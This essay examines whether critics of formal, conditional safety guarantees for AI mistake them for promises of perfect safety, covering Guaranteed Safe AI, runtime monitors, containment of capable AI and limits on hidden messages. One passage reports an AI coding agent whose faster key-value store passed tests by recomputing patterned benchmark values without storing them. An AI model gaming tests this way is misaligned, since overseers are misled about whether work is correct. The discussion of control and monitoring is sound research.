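# Do critics of formal safety guarantees for AI mistake conditional claims for promises of perfect safety?

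## What a conditional safety guarantee says

A conditional safety guarantee is a proof that a system stays safe as long as its listed assumptions are true. Engineers use such guarantees for aircraft controllers, railways and operating system kernels. Some researchers now want them for advanced artificial intelligence, and they complain that critics mistake these guarantees for promises of perfect safety. Many critics reply that they know about the assumptions, and that the assumptions contain the hard part of the problem.

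Guarantees of this kind come from two engineering disciplines. One is control theory, which deals with systems that measure and correct their own behavior. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the summary of a textbook chapter on feedback, gives thermostats and cruise control as examples. A sensor takes a reading, a computer compares it with the desired value, and a heater or an engine corrects the difference. Control engineers prove facts about this loop, for instance that a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded error.

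Formal methods do something similar for software and digital hardware. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) describes how an engineer specifies mathematically what the system does and what it should do, then proves that the first satisfies the second. Testing can find faults but can't show that there are none, because it covers only some of the possible runs, whereas a proof covers them all. In model checking, a program searches every state the system could reach. In theorem proving, people build an argument, with varying amounts of help from software, and a proof checker checks each step. Ter Beek and colleagues add that the result holds "at the level of abstraction that it is presented". The proof is about the description of the system and doesn't establish that the description fits the actual machine.

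### A car that can stop in time

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The car needs at most 0.5 s to react, and it holds its speed while it does so. After that the brakes slow it by 6 m/s² or more. With speed v, reaction time t and braking b, the longest distance it can need is

d = vt + v²/2b = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m.

If the sensors pick up the obstacle at 50 m, the car cannot hit it. Better brakes or a quicker reaction only shorten the stopping distance, so one line of algebra is enough to prove this for every car within these limits.

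If the same car is on ice and its brakes manage only 2 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 10 + 100 = 110 m, and the car reaches the obstacle still doing about 15 m/s. It is still true that a car braking at 6 m/s² or more stops within 43.3 m, but the theorem no longer applies to this car because it can't brake that hard.

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved a grown-up version of this result with a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. Their theorems have the form

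(init) → [M](guarantee),

which means that if the condition *init* is true at the start, then every run of the model M leads only to states where the guarantee is true. The part of their car that decides how to drive can be anything at all, including a neural network that is hard to analyse, as long as its requests stay within stated acceleration limits. A much simpler safety controller checks each request, and brakes as hard as it can if granting the request would leave too little room.

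Their formula for "too little room" has one term that the calculation above lacks. It allows for a car that is still accelerating, at a rate a, during the reaction time:

d = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/2b.

With a set to zero, the stopping distance is still 43.3 m. With a set to 4 m/s², it is 50.8 m, and the car hits the obstacle even on a dry road. The guarantee therefore needs the assumption that the car "holds its speed while it reacts", though the phrase reads like background detail.

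### From the model to the road

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, supply the vocabulary for what happened on the ice. They drew it up for a survey of published guarantees in control and verification. An *abstract guarantee*, written Ĝ, is a property proved of a mathematical model m together with whatever the engineers prepared in advance, x, such as training data or calibration logs. An *operational guarantee*, G, is the corresponding property of the real system w in its real environment e. The environment is everything outside the system that can affect it, other people and machines included. An *assumption*, A, is a condition on all four taken together, u = (w, e, m, x), and it must be the sort of condition that could turn out false. The three fit together like this:

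(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ can be read as "satisfies". If the model has the property and the assumption linking the model to the world is true, then the real system has the property too.

For the car, m is the pair of equations of motion, x might be the brake tests that gave the figure of 6 m/s², w is this particular car with its tyres, and e is tonight's road. The proof settles the left-hand term, which is about m and x. It cannot settle the middle term, because A is partly about the tyres and the road. Somebody has to measure those, since more algebra won't show whether the road has frozen.

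If an assumption is false, the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect safety. The car may still avoid a crash, because the driver may swerve or there may be grit on the last thirty metres.

Li and colleagues require that an assumption could turn out to be false. This excludes conditions such as "the environment behaves reasonably", since no observation would count as a violation. "The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s²" passes because an engineer can test it on a given road on a given day. Their own example of an assumption that involves all four elements is the "no distribution shift" condition from machine learning. It requires the data a system receives in operation to follow the same statistical pattern as the data its builders used to train and calibrate it. Statistical tests can detect a violation, and after one occurs, the confidence figures calculated from the old data are no longer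 supported.

### Four things a guarantee depends on

Where an assumption appears in a guarantee affects who has to check it and how it can go wrong.

Some conditions concern the **starting state**. Even a car that reacts instantly needs 33.3 m to stop, so it will hit an obstacle that first appears at 30 m. Selvaraj and colleagues prove safety only for a car that starts at a position and speed from which their controller can always stop in time. From any other combination, no controller could. The machine-checked correctness proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, also assumes a starting state. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof begins once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent initial state, so it doesn't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code.

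The **world model** is the mathematical description of the environment that engineers use to prove safety. It includes the braking figure and the assumption that the obstacle is stationary. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) adds a term for moving obstacles, which increases the room a robot needs by the distance the obstacle can cover before the robot has stopped. An obstacle approaching the car at 5 m/s covers about 19 m in the 3.8 s the car takes to react and stop, so the car needs 62.5 m of clear road but has only 50 m.

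Much less visible modelling choices can matter just as much. Selvaraj and colleagues describe a faulty distance formula under which the car could break its safety limit partway through a control cycle. The theorem prover accepts this formula if the model checks the safety limit only at the end of each full cycle, but the fault shows up if the model lets a cycle end at any moment.

The **safety specification** is the formal statement of which outcomes count as unsafe. "Does not hit a stationary obstacle ahead" does not cover a collision with the lorry behind, whose driver may not expect full braking. The seL4 developers warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent's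 version ran six times faster, but it did not keep the values it was given. No one had written down that requirement, and none of the correctness tests caught the failure. The benchmark's values followed a pattern, so the program could recompute each one when a test requested it, whereas values in real use are arbitrary. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a machine-checked proof would not have fixed either defect, the missing requirement or the unrealistic benchmark. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats engineers' old distinction between verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, which is checking that it is the right system to build.

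The last assumptions concern the **proof checker and the hardware**. A faulty checker could accept an invalid proof, though this is probably the smallest concern. The seL4 developers assume that their logic is consistent and that their checker handled this proof correctly, but they tell readers to worry about the other assumptions first. The hardware is a greater concern. The developers assume that the processor works as their formal model predicts and that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for one family of processors) are correct, and they concede that a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory would void the result.

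Recent work on AI agents also separates what is proved from what is assumed. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean for its formal core and separately lists the assumptions that anyone must satisfy to apply the theorems to a deployed agent.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

AI alignment researchers worry that an advanced system may pursue a goal its makers didn't intend, either because they specified their goal badly or because training instilled a different one, and that it may still behave well in tests. They fear that if such a system were much more capable than people, human interests would lose out, possibly permanently.

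Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to meet that worry with the kind of guarantee described above. They use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. They want the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to allow too much rather than too little. A model that allows at least everything the real system can do is a *sound overapproximation*, and whatever is safe in such a model is safe in reality. For example, a model in which a car brakes at 6 m/s² or more is a sound overapproximation on dry roads, because it includes cars that brake harder, but not on ice, where a car may brake less hard. The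 AI itself can remain a black box. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the scheme to AI agents that act through software tools, with the proof checked before each requested operation runs. It needs no model of the agent's reasoning, but its assumptions must cover every relevant change during execution, including changes from outside.

### Conditional is not the same as probabilistic

The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for may be a proof that failure cannot happen or a bound on its probability. The bound depends on the world model just as the proof does. "The car never hits the obstacle" and "the car hits the obstacle less than once in a million trips" make different claims about the model, but either can fail when the model is wrong. Even a proof that the probability of failure is zero shows only that it is zero relative to the world model.

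Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors, and each misses one obstacle in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If fog blinds both at once, their failures are not independent, and the true figure may be closer to one in a thousand. Estimates from road testing also depend on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But if human drivers get used to such vehicles and start driving more aggressively around them, that figure may no longer hold, even though the vehicle hasn't changed.

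Probability can also measure how far to trust the assumption. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system proved safe in its model for n steps, and suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. One should then expect the real system to stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and n is a million, this lower bound is about 37%. A controller that makes a decision every half second takes a million steps in just under six days. The real chance of staying safe may be far higher, since a wrong model need not lead to an accident, but the proof and the error rate together support only the 37% bound.

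## The charge that critics ignore the conditions

Critics of formal guarantees for AI point out that a proof is about a model, that every model leaves something out, and that the real system may therefore fail. Supporters often complain that these critics are ignoring conditions the supporters stated themselves. They argue, for example, that a proof of a car's stopping distance on dry roads does not show that the car will never crash, so a crash on ice would not refute it.

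*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the fullest recent version of this answer. Nora Ammann wrote the original proposal with Dalrymple and colleagues, but she speaks only for herself in the reply. She was responding mainly to Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. She groups the objections under six headings and concludes that some rest on misunderstanding, because the approach doesn't promise "100% safety" or try to give a highly advanced AI the right goals. She calls many of the others reasonable and argues only that they don't make the research a bad investment. So even she thinks only part of the criticism comes from misreading.

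### Perfect safety or a rough estimate

Dickson had written that supporters expect to prove failure rates of 0%, and that asking for rough estimates would be much more reasonable. Ammann calls this a "false dichotomy" and describes guarantees that fall between the two. A proof can settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether two subsystems ever run at the same time. It can also put a limit on a probability, as in her example of a guarantee that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of going above 15°C while it operates. A still weaker proof shows that a calculation would arrive at a correct limit if it ran for long enough. Ammann concedes that nobody can fully trust the number such a calculation gives at any particular moment, since it may have missed some way for things to go wrong, though more computing time makes the number more trustworthy.

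This partly answers Dickson's sentence. A proof that the chance of failure is at most 1% is mathematically certain but still allows for failure, so it is neither a promise of perfection nor a guess.

Ammann accepts that such a limit holds only relative to a model, and that no model is perfect, but she denies that the model has to be exact. A sound overapproximation may establish only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. She uses this against Dickson's objection that a guarantee would require detailed and complete data about the starting state of the world. A guarantee would require such data if the model had to predict a single exact outcome, but a model that only has to show that some quantity stays under a limit can work with much less.

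Ammann's boldest example is a test for whether a virus can infect people. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe, and by Ammann's account he thinks that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would take a molecule-by-molecule simulation of an entire body. She proposes to check every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. The test is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann offers this as an illustration, and says that the wider biological defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities. The guarantee is also conditional, because the predictions must never miss a dangerous pair and the virus must have no other way into a cell.

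Steve Omohundro, another contributor to the original proposal, complains in a comment below Ammann's reply that Hatfield-Dodds misread a different DNA example. Omohundro says that he and the physicist Max Tegmark never suggested that software should work out which sequences are safe for humans. They assumed a list of permitted sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and wanted a proof that the machine would make nothing else. If Omohundro is right about what Hatfield-Dodds had in mind, the criticism is clearly aimed at a claim that the proposal doesn't make. However, the proof Omohundro describes would still leave the board to determine which sequences are safe.

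### What the approach is for

Ammann doesn't claim that Guaranteed Safe AI will succeed, and says that it isn't a "full or general panacea to AI risk". She has in mind systems that are more capable than an AI that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm, but that still can't discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. She wants to contain such a system and get useful work out of it, without trying to change its goals.

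The method suits areas with well-understood science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann thinks it a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless there are so many people that their differences average out. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots either, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

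Someone who excludes chatbots is plainly not promising that all AI will be safe, so the charge is fair on this point. But Dalrymple and colleagues put the word "guaranteed" in the approach's name, which invites the mistake. One commenter who works on the approach compares it to some of the slices in a stack of Swiss cheese, where each slice is a partial defence that catches different failures, and adds that if people agree with this comparison, "guaranteed-safe AI" is a misnomer.

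### An old complaint

In September 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer attacked program verification in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*. In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*, verification researchers accused him of "gross misunderstanding" and said he was wrong to think that the purpose of verification was "an absolute guarantee" of correctness.

The first myth in Hall's *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* (1990) is that formal methods can guarantee perfect software. Hall supported formal methods and worked at Praxis Systems, which used them on commercial projects. He calls the myth "pernicious" because it makes people think of formal methods as all or nothing, so any fault in a formally developed program seems to refute the whole field. But he concedes that supporters sometimes seem to claim an absolute guarantee.

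Hall uses a crane to illustrate the gap between a proof and the real world. The crane's designer calculates with idealised parts of known mass and strength, and cannot prove that the real crane will behave as predicted. People trust the calculation anyway, because engineers understand well enough how such models correspond to real structures. Hall expects this trust to grow as a discipline matures. That is a good reason to accept conditional guarantees for cranes, but a weaker one for an AI more capable than people, since nobody has yet been able to compare models of such an AI with the real thing.

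Hall also describes a case in which formal methods helped without providing any guarantee. His company wrote a formal specification of about 340 pages for a set of software-engineering tools and did no proofs about it, but writing it exposed ambiguities and hidden errors. He reports that, across its projects, the company found more errors by inspecting formal specifications than by inspecting informal ones.

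Bowen and Hinchey (1995), in *Seven More Myths of Formal Methods*, call the belief in perfect software "ludicrous" and partly blame the popular science press, which in their view swung between deep criticism and extreme hyperbole. They worry more about naive users than about critics. Expecting perfection may lead a critic to reject a useful tool or a user to stop testing.

Alignment researchers were making the same complaint by 2013. In the post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns readers not to take "provable" security, safety or friendliness as a 100% guarantee. He writes that the specification may leave something out and the proof may contain a mistake. The institute called an advanced AI "Friendly" if its goals were good for people, but the misreading was so common that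 its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly".

People often accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, of advocating "provably friendly" AI. Muehlhauser first reported that he could find no example of Yudkowsky using that phrase. A year later he added a correction, because a reader had sent him several passages that could have contributed to the confusion, including one from 2008 with the words "provably correct Friendly AI". Like Hall, he admitted that his own side might have encouraged the misreading.

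In one of those passages, from 2005, Yudkowsky writes that if the logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He calls this the critical property of a proof, and grants that a proof doesn't give certainty, because the logic itself might be inconsistent. In an ordinary argument, each step adds its own chance of error. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that rewrites its own code, where small risks could add up over many rewrites.

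MIRI summed up its position by saying that an AI proved correct might work, and one not proved correct definitely wouldn't. Omohundro's 2025 comment similarly says that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, and doesn't claim that formal verification makes safety easy. So a critic who shows that a proof isn't enough hasn't contradicted either of them. But both make the strong claim that safety requires proof. The conditional form of a guarantee doesn't support that claim, which needs separate evidence about how systems without proofs turn out.

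### What control researchers say about their own guarantees

The charge comes mostly from formal-methods advocates and from alignment researchers who want to use formal methods. Control researchers state the conditions on their guarantees just as openly, but those quoted below don't accuse critics of ignoring those conditions.

Edward Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, complains about engineers who confuse a model with reality, not about critics of guarantees. He is writing about computers that control physical processes. An electrical engineer, he writes, may call a differential equation "the system" and then say that the system is stable, which is a fact about the equation. Lee thinks any definitive statement about a system, including that it is safe, is likewise about a model. He adds that a model only ever approximates reality, so engineers must also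 prove that a controller stays stable when the numbers in the model vary by reasonable amounts.

A physical system can match its model extremely closely when engineers build it to do so. Lee's example is digital circuits, which perform the same logical operation billions of times a second for years without an error, despite thermal noise and flaws in the crystal. An AI developer can rely on such a match for the processor, but not for the people who will use the AI, because they aren't built to fit a model.

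Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that control theory should be central to alignment, and asks for provable guarantees "under well-defined assumptions about AI capabilities and adversarial behaviour". Perrier replies to critics who think that AI systems are too complex to model, that the calculations take too much computation, or that any formal statement of human values gives an AI loopholes to exploit, but never accuses them in these replies of misunderstanding what a guarantee is. For systems as unpredictable as language models, Perrier thinks high-probability bounds may be more practical than absolute guarantees, and contrasts this approach with "some proposals for guaranteed safe AI" that might rely purely on deduction. Ammann also wants probability bounds, so even a writer sympathetic to formal methods can come close to the reading she rejects.

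Perrier's worked example shows how much a condition can carry. It treats the training of a language model as two equations:

w₍ₜ₊₁₎ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ

yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ

Here w is the list of the model's internal parameters, u is the correction that training applies at each step, and y is a safety score. The terms ξ and v are random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The second equation makes the score a weighted sum of the parameters, with known weights c, plus noise. For equations this simple, control theory gives a rule for choosing the correction with the lowest expected penalty. The safety of a real language model is nothing like a weighted sum of its parameters, so the result doesn't carry over to one. Perrier presents the equations as a toy model.

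In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) consider the harder case of an AI talking with a person. Control engineers use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions and assumptions about behaviour under which people can expect a system to operate safely. For aircraft collision avoidance, these include limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on a system that assists racing drivers, describes the domain as a "social contract" between the robot's operator, the public and policymakers. On that view, the robot is required to be safe whenever the conditions hold.

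In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. They propose a filter that checks each reply before the chatbot gives it, and replaces any reply that would leave the filter unable to keep the person safe. In this case the chatbot would specify a microwave-safe bowl. Their theorem has two main conditions. The conversation must start in a state that the filter rates as safe, and the person must take only actions the designers allowed for. The AI then never enters an internal state in which it judges that harm may have occurred.

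The designers can allow for anything a person might do, but then the chatbot may become too cautious to be useful. Or they can exclude reckless acts from the guarantee, such as knowingly doing something harmful. The guarantee would then not cover a child who understands the warning and uses the metal bowl anyway.

The conclusion also depends on what the AI can detect. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish real harm from harm that the AI infers, and point out that a chatbot may not readily detect that a racist remark has hurt someone. In such a case, every condition of the theorem could be true and the person could still be harmed.

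In other branches of engineering, they write, one can aspire to "if–then certificates", under which "a failure can only result from an explicit assumption being violated". They don't expect such certificates for generative AI in the foreseeable future, because it is extremely hard to say exactly how uncertain a learned model is. They expect statistical assurances instead, and warn that even a high-confidence assurance does not rule out very rare events with dramatic consequences.

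## Whether the critics misread the guarantees

The clearest candidate for a misreading, a sentence in Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay, fits the paper he quoted as evidence well enough. Dickson wrote that most advocates believe they can obtain proofs that "guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI software in the physical world. The paper, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), argues that powerful AI should run only if it carries a machine-checked proof that it obeys its requirements, and it doesn't mention probability until a list of research problems near the end.

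It doesn't fit Dalrymple and colleagues, whom Dickson criticised in the same essay. In their abstract they promise "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Dickson had quoted that phrase a few paragraphs earlier, along with their statement that the proof holds relative to the world model. He also quoted their example of a DNA synthesis machine, where the risk of harmful use has to stay "below a conservatively specified bound". A bound on a risk still allows some risk, so here Dickson misdescribed a text he was quoting.

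Dickson does understand conditional guarantees, though. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. He explains that they ruled out design errors in the system for all permitted inputs, but proved nothing about the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If so, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

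Dickson complained that advocates had mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades. So he and the advocates accuse each other of overlooking the same gap between the model and the world.

### How small the bound has to be

In a comment below the essay, Agustin Martinez Suñe wrote that Dickson's description was neither accurate nor fair. He said the safety specification can include probabilities, so the proposal needs only a bound on the chance of failure, not a failure rate of 0%. He added that a calculation that converges on the bound at a known rate would be acceptable in place of a formal proof.

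Dickson conceded that advocates differ and that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss probabilities quite a bit. But he thought the results people were excited about would need certainty, or something very close to it. A guarantee that a DNA machine will produce a bioweapon only 1% of the time is of little interest, he argued, because a single failure could be catastrophic and people will be trying to cause one.

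Dickson's essay describes what advocates expect to prove, while his reply describes what would be worth proving. Martinez Suñe was right about what advocates expect, but that doesn't settle what would be worth proving.

Suppose the machine wrongly accepts a dangerous order with a probability of 1%, independently each time. Someone who places 100 such orders then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the probability is instead one in a million, that chance falls to about 0.01%, so the machine is much safer even though the risk is not zero.

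Independence is a generous assumption, however, because if the machine always accepts the same 1% of dangerous sequences, an attacker who finds one can use it every time. A useful bound therefore has to hold for the worst input an attacker could choose, not just on average over typical inputs. Steve Omohundro made the same point in the discussion below Dickson's essay, writing that a system's statistical correctness doesn't matter to an adversary looking for odd cases. Dalrymple and colleagues use it to argue for guarantees, since an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. So the two sides largely agree about how strong a guarantee against attackers would have to be.

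Critics and proponents disagree about whether anyone can establish a bound on the risk. Dickson suspected that even 50% confidence that a DNA machine will do no harm would take nearly as much modelling as near-certainty, because both seem to require extremely detailed simulations of the AI and the physical world. He called this a sketch and invited counterexamples. If he is right, bounding the risk is hardly any easier than proving it is zero.

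His suspicion is plausible for a broad question like "will this sequence harm anyone?", but much less plausible for narrower ones. For example, Omohundro's proof that a machine makes only approved sequences would require a model of the machine, but not of a human body.

Loose bounds can also be useful in combination, a point Dickson leaves out. Like the car's two obstacle detectors, several weak safeguards can add up to a strong one if their failures are independent. Combining them helps more against accidents than against sabotage, because an attacker will look for something that defeats them all at once.

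One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man over DNA. The commenter said the proposal was to check narrow questions about what a machine is making, and that Dickson had replaced it with a simulation of every cell in the body. But Tegmark and Omohundro had written that an AI for biochemical design would not synthesize anything that wasn't "provably safe for humans". The passage doesn't mention an approved list, so Dickson's reading of the aim was natural. He was wrong to suppose that only a complete simulation could achieve it, since a conservative test like Ammann's wouldn't need one.

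### Why anyone would monitor a system with a guarantee

A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while a system operates, whether an assumption or a safety property still holds. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and was offered co-authorship, discussed runtime monitoring in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He called it an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!"

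Read literally, the remark treats the guarantee as unconditional. But if a car's stopping distance is proved only for dry roads, a sensor that detects ice is useful, and engineers can tell from the proof what to measure. Ammann wants monitors for the same reason. They would compare what happens with what the model predicts, and switch to a more cautious way of operating if the two diverge.

The sentence just before it suggests a better reading. There Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build "non-vacuous" sound overapproximations. A model in which a car may do anything is sound, because it includes all real behaviour, but vacuous, because it proves nothing. If a useful model were known to be sound, it would also allow everything the real system can do, so no observation could contradict it and a monitor that looks for contradictions would never raise an alarm. Anyone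 who plans to install that monitor is therefore admitting that the model might be wrong.

That's correct, but it is a problem only for someone who has claimed to be certain of the model. An engineer who is 99% sure has a good reason to add a monitor for the 1% chance that the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that sound and useful models of the relevant systems aren't feasible, and pointing out that guarantees have conditions doesn't answer it.

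### Promising more than the method covers

Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates' claims change with the argument they are making. When discussing feasibility, he wrote, they say the approach suits well-understood, closed domains and excludes natural language, but when arguing for its importance, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He wrote that they also present the approach as a complement to current safety practice while calling that practice irresponsible and inadequate. He acknowledged that these statements often come from different people.

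Here, a single post contains milder versions of both. Ammann writes that advanced AI should have to meet rigorous standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing can't supply rigorous, quantifiable guarantees. Later she says that the approach isn't promising for chatbots. These statements are consistent, but she doesn't spell out what follows from them. If very capable AI needs a guarantee and nobody can give one for chatbots, developers shouldn't release very capable chatbots, at least until some other method can show that they are safe.

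If the proposal amounts to "don't build such AIs", another commenter wanted that stated plainly, and if it means using them only for tasks that people can formally verify, an estimate of how much economically valuable work would be left.

One supporter accepted much of this in a separate discussion, and found it plausible that highly capable general-purpose chatbots won't be safe until researchers can give an AI the right values. But the supporter thought that world-changing economic growth doesn't require direct access to such chatbots, because people could agree on specifications and safeguards for narrow uses. Ammann similarly expects that many narrow applications, all made by the same process, could add up to wide coverage. Neither gives the estimate the commenter asked for.

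Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that the arguments that guarantees are important cover more systems than the arguments that they are feasible. He hasn't misread anything here. His complaint about how advocates present the approach is fair, but it doesn't show that the narrow applications would fail.

Dickson also called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. A respondent pointed out that the proposal was less than a year old and that several funded projects were under way to test it. AI systems have since become far better at finding proofs, but that doesn't remove the main difficulty. Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs, and he expected the trouble to come earlier, when people have to write the model and the specification.

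### Critics who spell out the conditions

Some critics are as careful as any advocate to say that the guarantees are conditional. In a 2021 forum discussion, a sceptic apologised for having seemed to attack a straw man, and agreed that formal specification is valuable but "only as good as the assumptions". The sceptic doubted that proofs about simple approximations could provide reliable guarantees about large models with complex behaviour, partly because realistic assumptions, such as those about biased humans, are very hard to formalise. They thought that being able to state theorems about advanced AI was "absolutely necessary for success" but nowhere near sufficient.

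The respondent called this a disagreement about degree more than kind. The respondent expected engineers to design AI systems that are easier to prove things about, and thought a proof could describe people in simple terms, without a detailed model of their biases. Both writers took for granted that a proof depends on its assumptions, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to find good ones.

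The same thing happened in the discussion of Dickson's essay. Omohundro argued that engineers have precise rules for building safe bridges, and that a proof checker could confirm that an AI's design follows them. Another commenter answered that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stay up, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still succeed. The proof would guarantee that the design follows the rules, on the assumption that bridges built to those rules stand. The commenter was questioning that assumption, which may hold for human engineers but not for a hostile AI. Omohundro agreed that current engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and proposed proving designs safe against everything that a specified class of adversaries could do.

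A third commenter discussed the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down a bridge in Baltimore. The commenter wrote that one could at most prove the safety "of a modeled power supply, against a modeled, enumerated range of threats". This describes a conditional guarantee well, and the commenter gave it as a reason to doubt that proofs would do better than ordinary safety engineering. Omohundro replied that nobody can prevent physical failures in general, but that designers can put accurate bounds on their probability and limit the damage.

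Ammann's critics raise similar doubts about people. She proposes requiring an AI to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information, which leaves almost no room for hidden messages. A reader pointed out that people would also have to be safe from any manipulation that takes fewer than some number N of bits, and that they could then use the AI no more than N times. This replaces a vague worry about manipulation with an assumption about a number, but the reader admitted that nobody yet knows a good value for N.

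### "Provably impossible"

Omohundro's answer about the ship is much milder than the paper Dickson had read. In that paper, Tegmark and Omohundro say that AI that carries proofs, running on hardware that checks them, is apparently "the only hope for a guaranteed solution to the control problem" (the problem of keeping advanced AI under human control), because "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They compare the hardware's guarantees to immutable laws of physics and say that breaking the hardware's rules would be "provably physically impossible".

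The word "provably" causes trouble because what is provably impossible in a model may still happen in the world. Omohundro himself later gave a good example, an attack on computer memory called Rowhammer. An attacker's program accesses certain memory cells repeatedly until bits in nearby cells flip, which can expose secret keys. In the digital description of the chip, accessing one cell never changes another, so one could prove the attack impossible. The attack still works because the real chip's electrical behaviour departs from that description. Omohundro concludes that engineers need a formal model of the electrical behaviour too. That might well stop Rowhammer, but any guarantee would then depend on the new model.

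The comparison with physics has the same weakness. People have to manufacture the secure hardware, install it and protect it from tampering, but the law that rules out perpetual motion machines holds whatever they do.

Tegmark and Omohundro also use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that safety requires a proof. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be derived from those axioms. So if no proof of safety exists, some situation that satisfies the axioms is unsafe. If the axioms completely describe a computer with finitely many states, that situation is a real way to break the safety rule, and a sufficiently capable AI might find it. But when the computer controls a laboratory full of people, the axioms describe only part of the situation, so the lack of a proof may show only that the description is incomplete.

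The paper qualifies its strongest claims elsewhere in the text. Tegmark and Omohundro say that security proofs need precise models of the hardware, of what an adversary can do and of which outcomes are unacceptable. They want the hardware that checks proofs to be safe against "specified levels of attack", and concede that an adversary who spends enough energy can probably destroy any device. They ask researchers to bound the error from treating a physical system as a computation, and to develop proofs that the probabilities of bad outcomes are below stated limits. They answer readers who ask how anyone could formally specify "don't harm humans" by saying that easier goals, such as cybersecurity, would already bring large benefits.

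Most of these conditions appear in the research problems and the questions and answers at the end. The claims about what is provably impossible come much earlier, together with the promise that a developer could be sure an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". A reader who finishes the paper can find the conditions, but someone who remembers its main argument will probably remember it as unconditional. One supporter, who writes a newsletter on Guaranteed Safe AI, thought the paper sounded too much like a plan to write down what alignment means and prove the software correct, and failed to present proofs as one partial defence among several.

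Researchers can also cause this confusion by leaving out a single phrase. In another online discussion, a researcher whose paper was about keeping AI agents open to correction complained that two readers were criticising what they expected the paper to claim. The readers had overlooked a condition in the abstract, which said that the safety layer works "in a large set of non-hostile universes". But the researcher had left a qualification out of another claim. When one reader reworded that claim to say that the layer "significantly increases the probability" of the desired result, the researcher agreed that this was the intended meaning.

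### The word "guaranteed"

In ordinary speech, a guarantee is closer to a promise than to a theorem with conditions, and the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" includes no reference to a model or a probability. Many more people will hear the name than read the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, which includes both.

Supporters disagree about how much the approach promises. After a commenter called the name a misnomer, Ammann replied that the Swiss cheese comparison didn't match how she thinks of the approach. This surprised the commenter, because Ammann had written that the approach isn't a panacea, and the commenter considers anything short of a panacea Swiss cheese. A third person suggested Ammann meant only that the approach is one of several defences and isn't itself a stack of imperfect ones. When supporters have to clarify this among themselves, critics can hardly be blamed for thinking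 the approach promises more.

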